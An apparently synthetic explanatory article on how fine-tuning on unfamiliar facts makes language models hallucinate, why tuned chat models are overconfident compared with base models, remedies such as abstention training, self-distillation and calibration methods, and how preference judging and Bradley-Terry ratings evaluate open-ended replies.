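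The network's activations provide more direct evidence. In a middle layer, the representations of held-out places shifted by about 5% while the model learned the question format. With random identifiers the shift stopped there, but with lifelike names it grew to about 11%.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found that fine-tuning can damage a model's existing knowledge before the model learns much from the new data. They trained a small model from scratch on biographies of invented people and then fine-tuned it on new people. Within a few hundred steps, it had lost much of what it knew about the old people and learned very little about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies reduced how much it had lost by the end but did not prevent the initial collapse. Stopping early therefore helps only if a model learns the useful part of its data before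 the damage starts, as it did in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments.

Researchers disagree about which part of the network is responsible. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and seems to store many of the facts. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention hardly changed during fine-tuning. They also reproduced the main pattern in a tiny network without attention, and concluded that new facts corrupt the feed-forward memory. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that models trained on unknown facts paid less attention to the name in the question. When the researchers penalized changes in the attention layers' output, the models lost less accuracy.

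Both findings could be right. Kaplan and colleagues trained only the feed-forward parts of their model and got nearly the same accuracy on held-out facts as with full training, 78.2%. The damage therefore doesn't require changes to attention parameters. But feed-forward changes alter the input to later layers, which can shift attention even when the attention parameters stay fixed.

### Which questions suffer

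Dang and colleagues examined how the harm spreads. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a subject of study and a university. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model further pre-training on the facts for 2,000 of these people, so the facts for the rest were new to it. They then ran SFT on questions about the known people, and compared the resulting model with versions trained the same way, except that one kind of question was about unknown people.

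After three epochs, a normal length for SFT, replacing the birth-year questions reduced accuracy on birth years from 54.9% to 25.2%. Replacing the university questions reduced accuracy on universities from 44.2% to 17.9%. Accuracy on the other kinds of question, which still had known examples in the training data, never fell by more than about 3 points. On real Wikidata questions, accuracy fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%.

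Known examples of the same kind gave a good deal of protection. For example, with the number of unknown birth years held fixed, the model did worse when the researchers removed the known birth years from the training data. This may be partly because the model had less practice with birth-year questions. Still, a mostly familiar dataset could do harm in one subject where everything is new to the model, so the overall share of unknown facts can be misleading.

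The harm also depended more on the question's wording than on its meaning. In one experiment, researchers trained the model on reasoning questions about unknown people, such as whether someone's birth year is an odd number. Accuracy fell by 25.6 points on the original questions, 16.6 points on similarly worded questions with a different meaning, such as whether the birth year is even, and only 6.7 points on the original questions asked in quite different words. Both interference and a habit tied to familiar phrasing would produce this pattern.

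### Questions the model never knew

All the held-out facts in Kaplan and colleagues' main experiments were highly known. Their results explain why a model starts to get facts about Milan wrong, but not why it makes up facts about a village that never appeared in its training data, which was the original worry.

This kind of fabrication begins before SFT. When Gekhman and colleagues asked their base model where Benedict is, its answers included Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas. The worked examples in the prompt all had answers, so a confident guess was a sensible continuation. Before any fine-tuning, Zucchet and colleagues' models began making overconfident predictions about people absent from their training data as soon as they learned facts about the people in it. The models were still less confident about the absent people, so their confidence levels contained some usable information about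 what they hadn't learned.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that during supervised fine-tuning a model learns a "blind guess" for questions it can't answer. On familiar examples, the model reduces its loss by connecting the question with the answer. On unfamiliar examples, it has no such connection to use, but it can still reduce its loss by giving each kind of reply a probability equal to how often it appears among those examples. When the model later gets an unfamiliar question, it falls back on this distribution.

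One test of the idea used Llama 2 7B and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In one fine-tuning dataset, the right answers to both familiar and unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In a second, the answers to the unfamiliar questions were all B or C. Both fine-tuned models tended to choose the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the predictions of the model trained on the first dataset approached an even spread over the four letters, while those of the model trained on the second approached half B and half C.

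The researchers did the same with trivia questions that needed a written answer. A model trained on the correct answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A model trained to reply "I don't know" to the unfamiliar examples increasingly gave that reply to new unfamiliar questions. In a control, the researchers assigned the same number of "I don't know" replies to random examples, and the resulting model abstained just as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

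This experiment is the best evidence for Schulman's argument about facts a model never learned. Each comparison used the same questions and base model and changed only the replies to unfamiliar examples, which determined whether the model guessed or abstained. Interference isn't a rival explanation, because the model has no stored answer for new facts to disturb. The experiment doesn't show how a general assistant would behave, since each model learned a single task, and Kang and colleagues note that many real questions are partly familiar.

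### Leaving out what the model doesn't know

The most obvious remedy is to remove the unknown facts from the demonstrations. When Kaplan and colleagues did this, their model still scored 95.8% on held-out facts. Gekhman and colleagues report that removing them did not reduce accuracy, even when they stopped training at the best point. They also report that the developers of Llama 3 tried to keep their SFT examples in line with what the model had learned in pre-training.

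But it's easy to filter too strictly. Gekhman and colleagues' model scored 40.5% after training on only highly known facts and 43.6% after training on "maybe known" ones, mainly because it got better at recalling other partly known facts. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, training on highly known facts lowered accuracy on weakly known ones from about 16% to 4–5%, while training that included unknown facts lowered it only to about 14%.

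Training on "maybe known" facts can also make a model forget facts it knew well. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Qwen2-7B only on facts in this group, then tested again how well it knew each fact. About 21% of the facts that had been highly known dropped to a lower group, although some of this was chance variation between tests. They recommend a second round of training on the facts that are now "maybe known", along with some highly known facts to prevent forgetting.

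Filtering also takes a lot of computing, and it is hard to apply to ordinary demonstrations. A short answer is either right or wrong, but a long reply may contain a dozen facts, only eight of which the model learned in pretraining. Someone would have to separate those eight from the other four and rewrite the reply. Developers also have to repeat the work for each base model, because each has learned different facts.

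When a dataset already contains many unknown facts, putting known facts at the end of training can help. Dang and colleagues trained a model first on unknown facts only, then on known facts, which made up 20% of all the data. Its accuracy on questions about the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and was higher than when the same examples were shuffled together. Finishing with only 5% known facts also did better than shuffling.

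### Training the model to abstain

Unfamiliar examples can be useful if the model learns to respond to them differently. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", in a dataset that was half unknown, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. The ordinary version answered all of them and got 43.0% right. The accuracy figures alone make abstention look better than it is, so it helps to count what happens to 100 questions:

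| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer to every question | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts | 36 | 22 | 41 |

(The second row adds up to 99 because of rounding.) The model gave about 35 fewer wrong answers and about 7 fewer right ones. That's probably a good trade for medical questions, but not for a pub quiz with no penalty for wrong answers. After 50 epochs of training, accuracy on the answered questions was 61.8%, so replacing the answers also prevented most of the damage from long training.

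In R-Tuning, Zhang and colleagues train the model to say how sure it is instead of withholding the answer. They ask the base model each training question once and compare its answer with the correct one. They then fine-tune it on the correct answer in every case, adding "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. Asking once takes much less compute than collecting 170 answers, but a single answer can be right by luck, especially on a multiple-choice test. R-Tuning also trains the model on unfamiliar facts, so it may not prevent interference.

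R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning on average precision in 10 of 12 comparisons, though usually by less than 3 points. Average precision is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The gains of 10 points or more all came from the largest model, LLaMA-13B, whose score on familiar subjects in MMLU rose from 51.9 to 68.9.

On three sets of questions that have no proper answer, such as those with false premises, R-Tuned models refused between 87% and 99%, compared with 1% to 35% for ordinarily fine-tuned models. These figures don't measure needless refusals, since a model that refused everything would score 100%. Kang and colleagues' control shows that a developer could end up with such a model if the "I don't know" examples don't match the gaps in the model's knowledge, because it then learns to abstain but not when. A dataset of abstentions made for one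 model could therefore be wrong for another.

"I don't know" is also a poor reply to a request for a biography when the model could get half of it right. For longer texts, Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 2 for each true statement and −3 for each false one. Checking every statement was too slow, so a reward model estimated the rewards. Like the model it was training, the reward model was unreliable on unfamiliar facts. When the researchers trained it on text from GPT-3.5, it scored unfamiliar statements far too high. They then trained it on text from the same base model, whose statements on unfamiliar subjects were mostly false, so it learned to give such statements low scores.

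With this more cautious reward model, the share of true statements rose from 47% after SFT to 64% in biographies, and from 45% to 80% in plot summaries. The replies became vaguer on unfamiliar subjects. The SFT model's reply about *Sam and Friends* described a small, yellow, furry dog who lives with a boy called Jimmy. The reply from the model trained with the cautious reward model described a series of short films featuring puppets, and only the "short films" part was wrong.

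### Limiting what SFT can change

Sometimes developers want the model to learn new facts, or can't tell which facts are new. They can then leave the demonstrations alone and restrict how training changes the model. Kaplan and colleagues tried several methods on their mixture of known and unknown facts. These are some of the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, in per cent:

| Training method | Unknown facts learned | Held-out known facts right |
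|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8 | 83.4 |
| Penalty on changes to parameters | 94.9 | 80.9 |
| Self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |

Updating only the attention layers protected the old facts because the model learned almost none of the new ones. It still learned the question format, although its accuracy on the known training facts was 94.6%, compared with 99.0% for ordinary SFT. In larger models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, training all the attention parameters still caused forgetting, so the researchers had to train just one of the four matrices in each attention layer.

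*Self-distillation* lets the model learn new facts while holding its predictions close to those of an earlier version of itself. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the format, and saved a copy. This copy became the teacher. They then trained on the full mixture with the loss

L = L_task + λ L_distill

L_task is the ordinary SFT loss, and L_distill is the average over token positions of

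τ² KL( softmax(z_teacher / τ) ‖ softmax(z_student / τ) )

The z's are the two models' scores for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns them into probabilities. The temperature τ controls how much the comparison focuses on the most likely tokens, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The researchers used τ = 0.5 and λ = 1. On held-out facts, the model finished about 2 points below the peak, compared with 15 for ordinary SFT. It learned the new facts nearly as well, but more slowly. A larger λ preserved old knowledge better but slowed learning further.

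The penalty on parameter changes failed because it treated all changes alike, whether or not they affected old facts. Self-distillation acts on the model's predictions instead. In the experiment with 10,000 realistic place names, applying it to only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position still reduced the loss from about 10 points to 3. Applying it to 76 random tokens had no effect. The likely tokens include competing answers, such as other countries, and keeping their probabilities in proportion seems to protect the old facts. Self-distillation takes more computing because every training step also needs the teacher's predictions.

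### A test on ordinary instructions

Real demonstrations seldom consist of 8,000 unknown facts in question form. Kaplan and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the same small Qwen model on 15,000 Alpaca examples, in which facts turn up only in passing. They tested it on 229 factual questions that the base model had known well, and used AlpacaEval to check that it still learned to be an assistant:

| Training | AlpacaEval score after 4 epochs (%) | Facts right after 5 epochs (%) | Points below the peak |
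|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.8 | 82.0 | – |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5 | 79.5 | 7.4 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3 | 85.2 | 1.7 |
| Attention layers only | 47.2 | 86.0 | 0.9 |

Attention-only training lost about 3 points on AlpacaEval, while self-distillation lost none. Self-distillation scored slightly higher than ordinary SFT, but the difference may be due to chance, since repeated tests of the same base model differed by up to 2 points.

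Ordinary SFT also did only modest factual damage. The model trained this way scored 2.6 points below the base model, a difference of about six questions. The 7.4-point drop is measured from its peak of 86.9%, which it reached after three epochs. Neither remedy scored that high at any stage, so a developer who stopped there would have needed neither. But judged by AlpacaEval scores, the better stopping point was four epochs, by which time accuracy on the factual questions had already fallen to 80.3%.

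## Why chat models are surer than they should be

Fabrication does less harm if a model's confidence shows which answers need checking. But chat models are often nearly certain of wrong answers. The base models they came from are usually better calibrated, meaning their confidence more closely matches how often they are right.

### Three kinds of confidence

Suppose we ask a model where Benedict is and it answers "Texas". We can measure its confidence in at least three ways:

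- *Token probability* is the probability that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. If the answer has several tokens, researchers usually take some kind of average.
- *Agreement* is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. If 30 samples out of 50 put Benedict in Texas, however they word it, the model's confidence is 60%.
- *Stated confidence* is what the model replies when we ask how sure it is, such as "80%" or "fairly high".

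Some methods combine these. P(True), for example, prompts the model to judge whether a given answer to a question is correct, and uses the probability of the token "true" as a measure of confidence.

A model can be well calibrated by one measure and badly by another. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that people who use a chat model see only its text, so they rely on stated confidence and signs such as hedging. Token probabilities matter more for software that decides whether to show an answer or look something up first.

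### Measuring calibration

A model is perfectly calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), we sort N answers into groups of similar confidence, usually ten, and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m. Suppose a model answers ten questions. It is 90% confident in each of five answers and gets three of them (60%) right, a gap of 30 percentage points. It is 50% confident in each of the other five and gets two (40%) right, a gap of 10 points. Each group contains half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20.

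A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. This model got five answers out of ten right, so if it had been 50% confident in all of them, its ECE would have been zero, but nobody could have used its confidence to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. The Brier score takes this into account. It is the average squared difference between the confidence pᵢ in each answer and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

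Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The best possible score is zero, which a model would get by having 100% confidence in its right answers and none in its wrong ones. The model in the example scores 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get with 50% confidence in every answer.

Developers rarely publish either number. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers working with open models.

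### Base and tuned models compared

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, using the probability of each answer letter as the confidence. They ran the tuned models with the chat template and also with the plain prompt that they gave the base models, to separate the effect of the template from that of the training:

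| Model | Accuracy, base (%) | Accuracy, tuned with template (%) | ECE, base | ECE, tuned without template | ECE, tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 69.1 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 | 79.3 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 | 73.0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 | 83.2 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 | 58.1 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
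| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 74.5 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Post-training raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 percentage points on average, and the template added another 2.7. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 points with post-training and another 1.1 with the template. ECE rose by 5 points for Llama 3.1 70B but by 36 for Gemma 3 4B. Gemma 3 4B got 58% of the questions right and had an ECE of 0.42, the same as if it had been certain of every answer. In each family, the smaller model ended up worse calibrated than the larger one.

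The pattern is similar for short factual questions without answer options. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave about 22,000 of them to five pairs of base and tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted near-certain errors, which are wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 95%. Each base model made 38 to 104 such errors, while each tuned model made 560 to 2,061.

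Huang, Li and colleagues attribute most of the increase in near-certain errors to changes in the parameters, but for two of the three models they tested without the template, most of it seems to come from the template. Llama 3 8B made 18 near-certain errors as a base model, 637 after tuning with the template, and 108 after tuning without it. Removing the template eliminated about 85% of the increase for Llama, about two thirds for Qwen3 8B and about half for Mistral 7B. The template may matter more when a model writes its own answer than when it chooses a letter. The size of the increase is uncertain because base models make so few near-certain errors. For Qwen3 8B, the number rose 35-fold in one of the paper's experiments and tenfold in another.

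### Confidence in the model's own answers

The template also marks who gave an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put each of a question's four options in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and asked the tuned model how likely that option was to be correct. The model had not chosen any of these answers, so only placement in the assistant's turn marked an answer as the model's own.

That made the models more confident. On average, their confidence was 15.8 points higher in the assistant's turn with P(True), 18.1 points higher when they gave a percentage and 26.8 points higher when they chose a phrase between "very low" and "very high". ECE was higher by 9.8, 17.9 and 26.1 points. The request for a percentage referred to "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, so the wording may have contributed to the difference in the percentage results. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was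 also more confident in answers in its own turn, by between 7.6 and 22.2 points.

Only one of the four options can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. Their total averaged between 198% and 315% in the assistant's turn and between 135% and 243% in the user's, depending on the method, so the models were overconfident in both.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model takes an answer in the assistant's turn as evidence that the answer is right, since it would presumably not have given the answer without good reason. We would expect the opposite result from sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with the user, which should make them more confident in the user's answers.

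### Why base models tend to be calibrated

Nobody trains a base model to report its confidence, so its good calibration needs an explanation. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, propose one that depends on the training loss:

1. Suppose a model is 70% confident in its main answer to a certain set of questions but right only 60% of the time. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce its average loss. With two possible answers, the loss would fall from about 0.70 to 0.67.
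2. Pre-training reduces this same loss over an enormous amount of text. If the correction is easy to learn, the model should have learned it already.
3. The correction is easy to learn only if the model can tell how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing. To become less confident that the capital of France is Paris, for example, it has to lower the probability of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" together.

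Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind would reduce its loss. The rest of the argument is partly conjecture, so they tested its predictions in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence.

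Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. A small model has learned fewer facts, but it can still assign suitably low confidence to its guesses.

Base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step about mathematics. On school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but many samples ended with a different one. This fits the third step, since a model usually can't predict the result of a calculation before doing it.

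### Which stage causes the overconfidence?

SFT uses the same loss as pre-training, so by this theory it could leave a model calibrated. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning or DPO. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B and found that the base and SFT versions were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO.

Rewards can favour certainty. Suppose a model has to judge whether its own answers are right, and earns one point for each correct judgement. If 70% of its answers are right, it earns 0.7 points on average by always judging "yes", but only 0.58 by judging "yes" at random 70% of the time. With SFT on the same judgements, the loss is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 70%. Preference training can add to this overconfidence if the judges like a confident tone.

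*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) compared SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO by using each to train a copy of the same chat model on the same questions. The model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen, had already been through reinforcement learning. Its average expected calibration error (ECE) over seven tests fell from 0.163 to 0.034 after SFT, but only to 0.135 after further reinforcement learning and 0.117 after DPO.

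Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion about SFT in *BaseCal*. They used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, to test versions of Olmo 2 7B from successive stages of post-training, and found that every stage made calibration worse. ECE was 0.163 after SFT, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after reinforcement learning. About three quarters of the final error was already there after SFT.

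Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, also found that SFT alone can worsen calibration. They fine-tuned three base models on two general instruction datasets and tested them on two multiple-choice exams, one in 29 languages and the other in 42. ECE rose in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and exam. On the 42-language exam, fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B on one of the datasets raised its ECE from 0.05 to 0.32, while its accuracy rose only from 33% to 37%. The increases in ECE for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B were 0.05 or less.

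The overconfidence spread even to languages missing from the fine-tuning data. In Yoruba, for instance, a model became more confident but no more accurate. SFT on English can therefore make a model seem more reliable in languages where it has learned nothing new.

Much of the conflict between these results could come from the training data. The theory predicts calibration only on questions like those in training, and Xie and colleagues took their data from the training portions of the same seven benchmarks they used for testing. They also included the model's own answers, labeled right or wrong. This gave the model direct evidence of how often it was wrong, which ordinary demonstrations don't provide. Their experiment shows that SFT can teach a model to judge its own answers, but it doesn't show that SFT on ordinary conversations does so. Their model also started out overconfident, so SFT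 had room to improve its calibration, whereas Olmo 2 started SFT as a base model.

The two teams also measured confidence differently. Tan and colleagues averaged the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Suppose a model gives the first token of a four-token name a probability of 0.3 and each of the other three a probability of 1. The average is 0.83, but the model would give that name in only 30% of samples, so Nakkiran and colleagues would record a confidence of 30%. SFT makes wording more predictable, so it could raise the average without raising the model's confidence in the fact. Neither team applied both measures to the same models, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure.

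*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) provides further evidence that the effect of SFT on confidence depends on how confidence is measured. It tested SFT for translation, question answering or mathematics, using six models and 12 measures of confidence. SFT made confidence worse at ranking good answers above bad ones in 112 of the 216 combinations of task, model and measure, and better in the other 104. Scores based on token probability tended to become too high, and scores based on agreement too low. In one example, a model correctly answered that lightning can strike the same place twice, with a confidence of 0.39. After SFT, it answered that lightning never does, with a confidence of 0.70.

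On reasoning tasks, it also matters when we measure confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) reports that a model trained by reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it began to reason, but its confidence in completed solutions was the most useful for picking out reliable ones. After SFT, confidence in reliable and unreliable solutions often overlapped, perhaps because the model had learned to write them all in a similar style.

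Ordinary SFT can therefore cause overconfidence by itself, and later stages often add to it. The training loss can favour calibration, as Nakkiran and colleagues' theory explains, but it offers little protection when test questions differ from the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning does not have to cause overconfidence if the reward takes confidence into account.

### Stated confidence and repeated justifications

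Tuned models may also give less varied reasons for their answers. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) tested three pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks. For each chosen answer, they measured its token probability, asked the model for its confidence as a percentage and sampled five justifications.

Stated confidence was higher after tuning in all nine comparisons. Llama 3.1 8B got 82.2% of one set of science questions right both before and after tuning, but its average stated confidence rose from 49% to 90%. The base model had been underconfident, so this rise made its stated confidence more accurate. The ECE for stated confidence fell from 0.33 to 0.09, while the ECE for token probability rose slightly.

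The ECE for token probability rose in all nine comparisons, but the ECE for stated confidence fell in six. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' experiments, tuned models always had a higher ECE for stated confidence than their base models. The results probably differ because the questions did. Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the answer the model had chosen, which was usually right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options, so a model that gave high confidence to every option was wrong three times out of four.

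The five justifications also became more alike after tuning in every comparison. A smaller range of phrases doesn't fully explain this, because the share of different two-word sequences fell in six comparisons but rose in three. On one benchmark, the justifications were still more alike when Proskurina and colleagues compared only questions where both versions chose the same answer and cut the justifications to equal lengths. Someone who asks a chat model to explain its answer again may therefore get much the same argument, which is little reason to become more confident in the answer.

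Repeated sampling can miss errors for a similar reason. It exposed many of the errors of Apple's on-device model, but Huang, Li and colleagues found that for 68% of tuned models' near-certain errors, sampling again produced the same false answer. A measure of how closely the sampled answers agreed in meaning ranked right answers above wrong ones 78% of the time for base models but only 51% for tuned ones, barely better than guessing.

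### Scoring answers with the base model

If the base model is better calibrated, we can use it to check the chat model. In the simpler version of BaseCal, the chat model writes an answer and the base model calculates the probability of each token in it. The average of these probabilities is the confidence. On TriviaQA, this reduced ECE from 0.17 to 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.34 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.21 to 0.03 for Olmo 2 7B. On Natural Questions, where the models were initially much more overconfident, ECE still ranged from 0.23 to 0.32.

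This method requires a second model of the same size, and many companies don't release their base models. Tan and colleagues also tried a version that needs less computation, in which a single linear layer converts the chat model's final activations into an approximation of the base model's. Training this layer took at most 10,000 questions, without their correct answers. To answer questions, this version needs the base model's output layer but not the rest of that model. Over five tests and three models, its average ECE was 0.186, compared with 0.164 for the full method. Since this simple conversion works nearly as well, post-training probably leaves much of the information about confidence in the network. The researchers tested only questions with short answers, so the method may not work for long replies.

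Developers who have correct answers to a set of questions can instead choose a temperature that brings the model's probabilities into line with its accuracy. This gave a lower ECE than BaseCal in most tests. But a temperature chosen on one set of questions often gave much worse calibration on another, while BaseCal's linear layer worked about as well on new questions.

### Presenting the answer as the user's

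Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' remedy requires no training. After the chat model answers, we start a new conversation, put the question and answer in the user's turn, and ask how likely the answer is to be correct. This works even with models whose parameters are secret. On open-ended MMLU questions, presenting the answer as the user's rather than the model's lowered ECE by an average of 6 points when confidence was measured with P(True), 15 with percentages and 18 with phrases.

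The benefit was less consistent for some models. For example, Llama 3.1 70B's stated confidence improved by only about 2 points on multiple-choice questions. The method also takes an extra call to the model, and the totals well above 100% show that it reduces overconfidence but doesn't eliminate it.

### Changing the training

Label smoothing modifies the SFT loss by lowering the target probability of each demonstrated token slightly below 1 and spreading the remainder evenly over the whole vocabulary. This discourages near-certainty. With a smoothing rate of 0.1, Gemma 2 2B had an ECE of 0.04 on the 42-language exam, compared with 0.32 after ordinary SFT on the same data, and its accuracy was almost the same. Huang, Lu and colleagues needed no examples in the other languages, but they warn that too much smoothing can reduce accuracy.

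A more direct approach is to include confidence in the training targets, much as R-Tuning does with "I am sure" and "I am unsure". Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) do this with percentages in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They start from a problem with reinforcement learning, where a reward can penalise overconfidence but acts only on replies the model produces. When they asked three reasoning models for their confidence, fewer than 5% of replies gave a figure below 50%, so training rarely had the chance to reward low confidence.

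Their method, CalibSFT, adds a round of SFT before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each reply gets a confidence target

c = 0.5 q + 0.5 z

where q is the share of the 50 replies that were right, and z is 1 if this reply was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the model solved a problem 30 times out of 50, the target is 0.8 for its right replies and 0.3 for its wrong ones. The average target is then 0.6, which matches the success rate. Many questions are so easy or so hard that 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1, so the researchers sample equally from every target value. The loss mask counts the stated confidence in all replies but the reasoning only in right ones, so the model learns to have low confidence in its mistakes without learning to repeat them.

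The researchers tested Qwen3 8B, which was already a chat model, on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight others that mostly contained factual questions:

| Training | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Reinforcement learning for right answers only | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for miscalibration | 0.14 | 0.31 |
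| CalibSFT, then the same reinforcement learning | 0.09 | 0.18 |

CalibSFT alone left accuracy almost unchanged, but it made the model's confidence slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in subjects other than mathematics. Adding reinforcement learning more than made up for this. Starting with CalibSFT lowered the ECE for all five reinforcement learning methods that Wang and colleagues tried, both in mathematics and in other subjects. However, all the training questions were mathematical, and calibration in other subjects remained about twice as bad as in mathematics.

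## Judging open-ended replies by preference

Accuracy and calibration only make sense for questions with right answers. A request for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii has no single right answer, since thousands of different posts would do. Counting the words a reply shares with a reference answer doesn't help much, because two good posts may have few words in common. Developers therefore often show two replies to a person, or to another language model, and ask which is better.

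Judges could instead give each reply a mark out of 10. Marking takes less work when there are many models, since 10 models make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. But marks depend heavily on who gives them. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models mark one another's replies to the same questions. Qwen 2.5 7B's replies got an average of 8.0 from Qwen itself and 6.0 from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Comparing two replies avoids much of this problem because a strict judge is strict with both.

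### One comparison, step by step

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, give an example that shows how a comparison works:

1. A user asks what happens to the money supply when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, and then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life.
2. Two models reply. LLaMA-13B, a base model, repeats phrases about increasing the money supply. Vicuna-13B, the same model after SFT, writes a short paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment.
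3. A program hides the models' names, labels the replies A and B, and decides which one comes first.
4. The judge receives instructions on what to look for, often as a rubric. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, uses one with five criteria: accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. People who vote on public sites simply choose the reply they like better.
5. The judge answers A, B or tie, and a model judge usually explains its choice. In this case GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's reply and described it as relevant and accurate.
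6. The developer repeats this for many prompts and combines the verdicts into a win rate or a rating.

### From votes to ratings

Win rates are easy to compare if every model faces the same rival. On a site where models meet many different opponents, though, a model could have a high win rate because its opponents were weak. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, allows for this by giving each model a rating R that predicts its chance of beating any other:

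P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

The expected result depends only on the difference between the two models' ratings. Models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a model rated 400 points higher should win ten times for every loss. The 400 sets the scale, which comes from chess.

Suppose A beats B in 64 of 100 votes. The rating difference that predicts 64% is 400 × log₁₀(64/36), or about 100 points. If B also beats C in 64 of 100 votes, C is rated about 100 points below B. A is then about 200 points above C and should beat it about 76% of the time, although nobody has compared them.

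Suppose A and C do meet, and A wins only 70 of 100 votes. No set of ratings fits all three results exactly, so the program chooses the ratings that make the observed votes most probable. These put A about 83 points above B, and B about 83 points above C. They predict that A beats B 62% of the time, B beats C 62% of the time, and A beats C 72% of the time. The method would do much worse if A usually beat B, B usually beat C and C usually beat A, because no list of ratings can place every model above the one it usually beats. It also needs a chain of comparisons connecting all the models, and votes that fairly represent how each model performs.

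### Four well-known benchmarks

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, opened in 2023. Visitors type any prompt, see replies from two anonymous models and vote on which is better. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It collected about 30,000 votes in its first month and now ranks models by Bradley-Terry ratings.

The other three benchmarks use model judges, which are much faster and cheaper:

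| Benchmark | Prompts | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Whatever visitors ask | Visitors | Bradley-Terry rating |
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions in eight subjects | GPT-4 | Mark out of 10, or comparison |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 instructions | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo |
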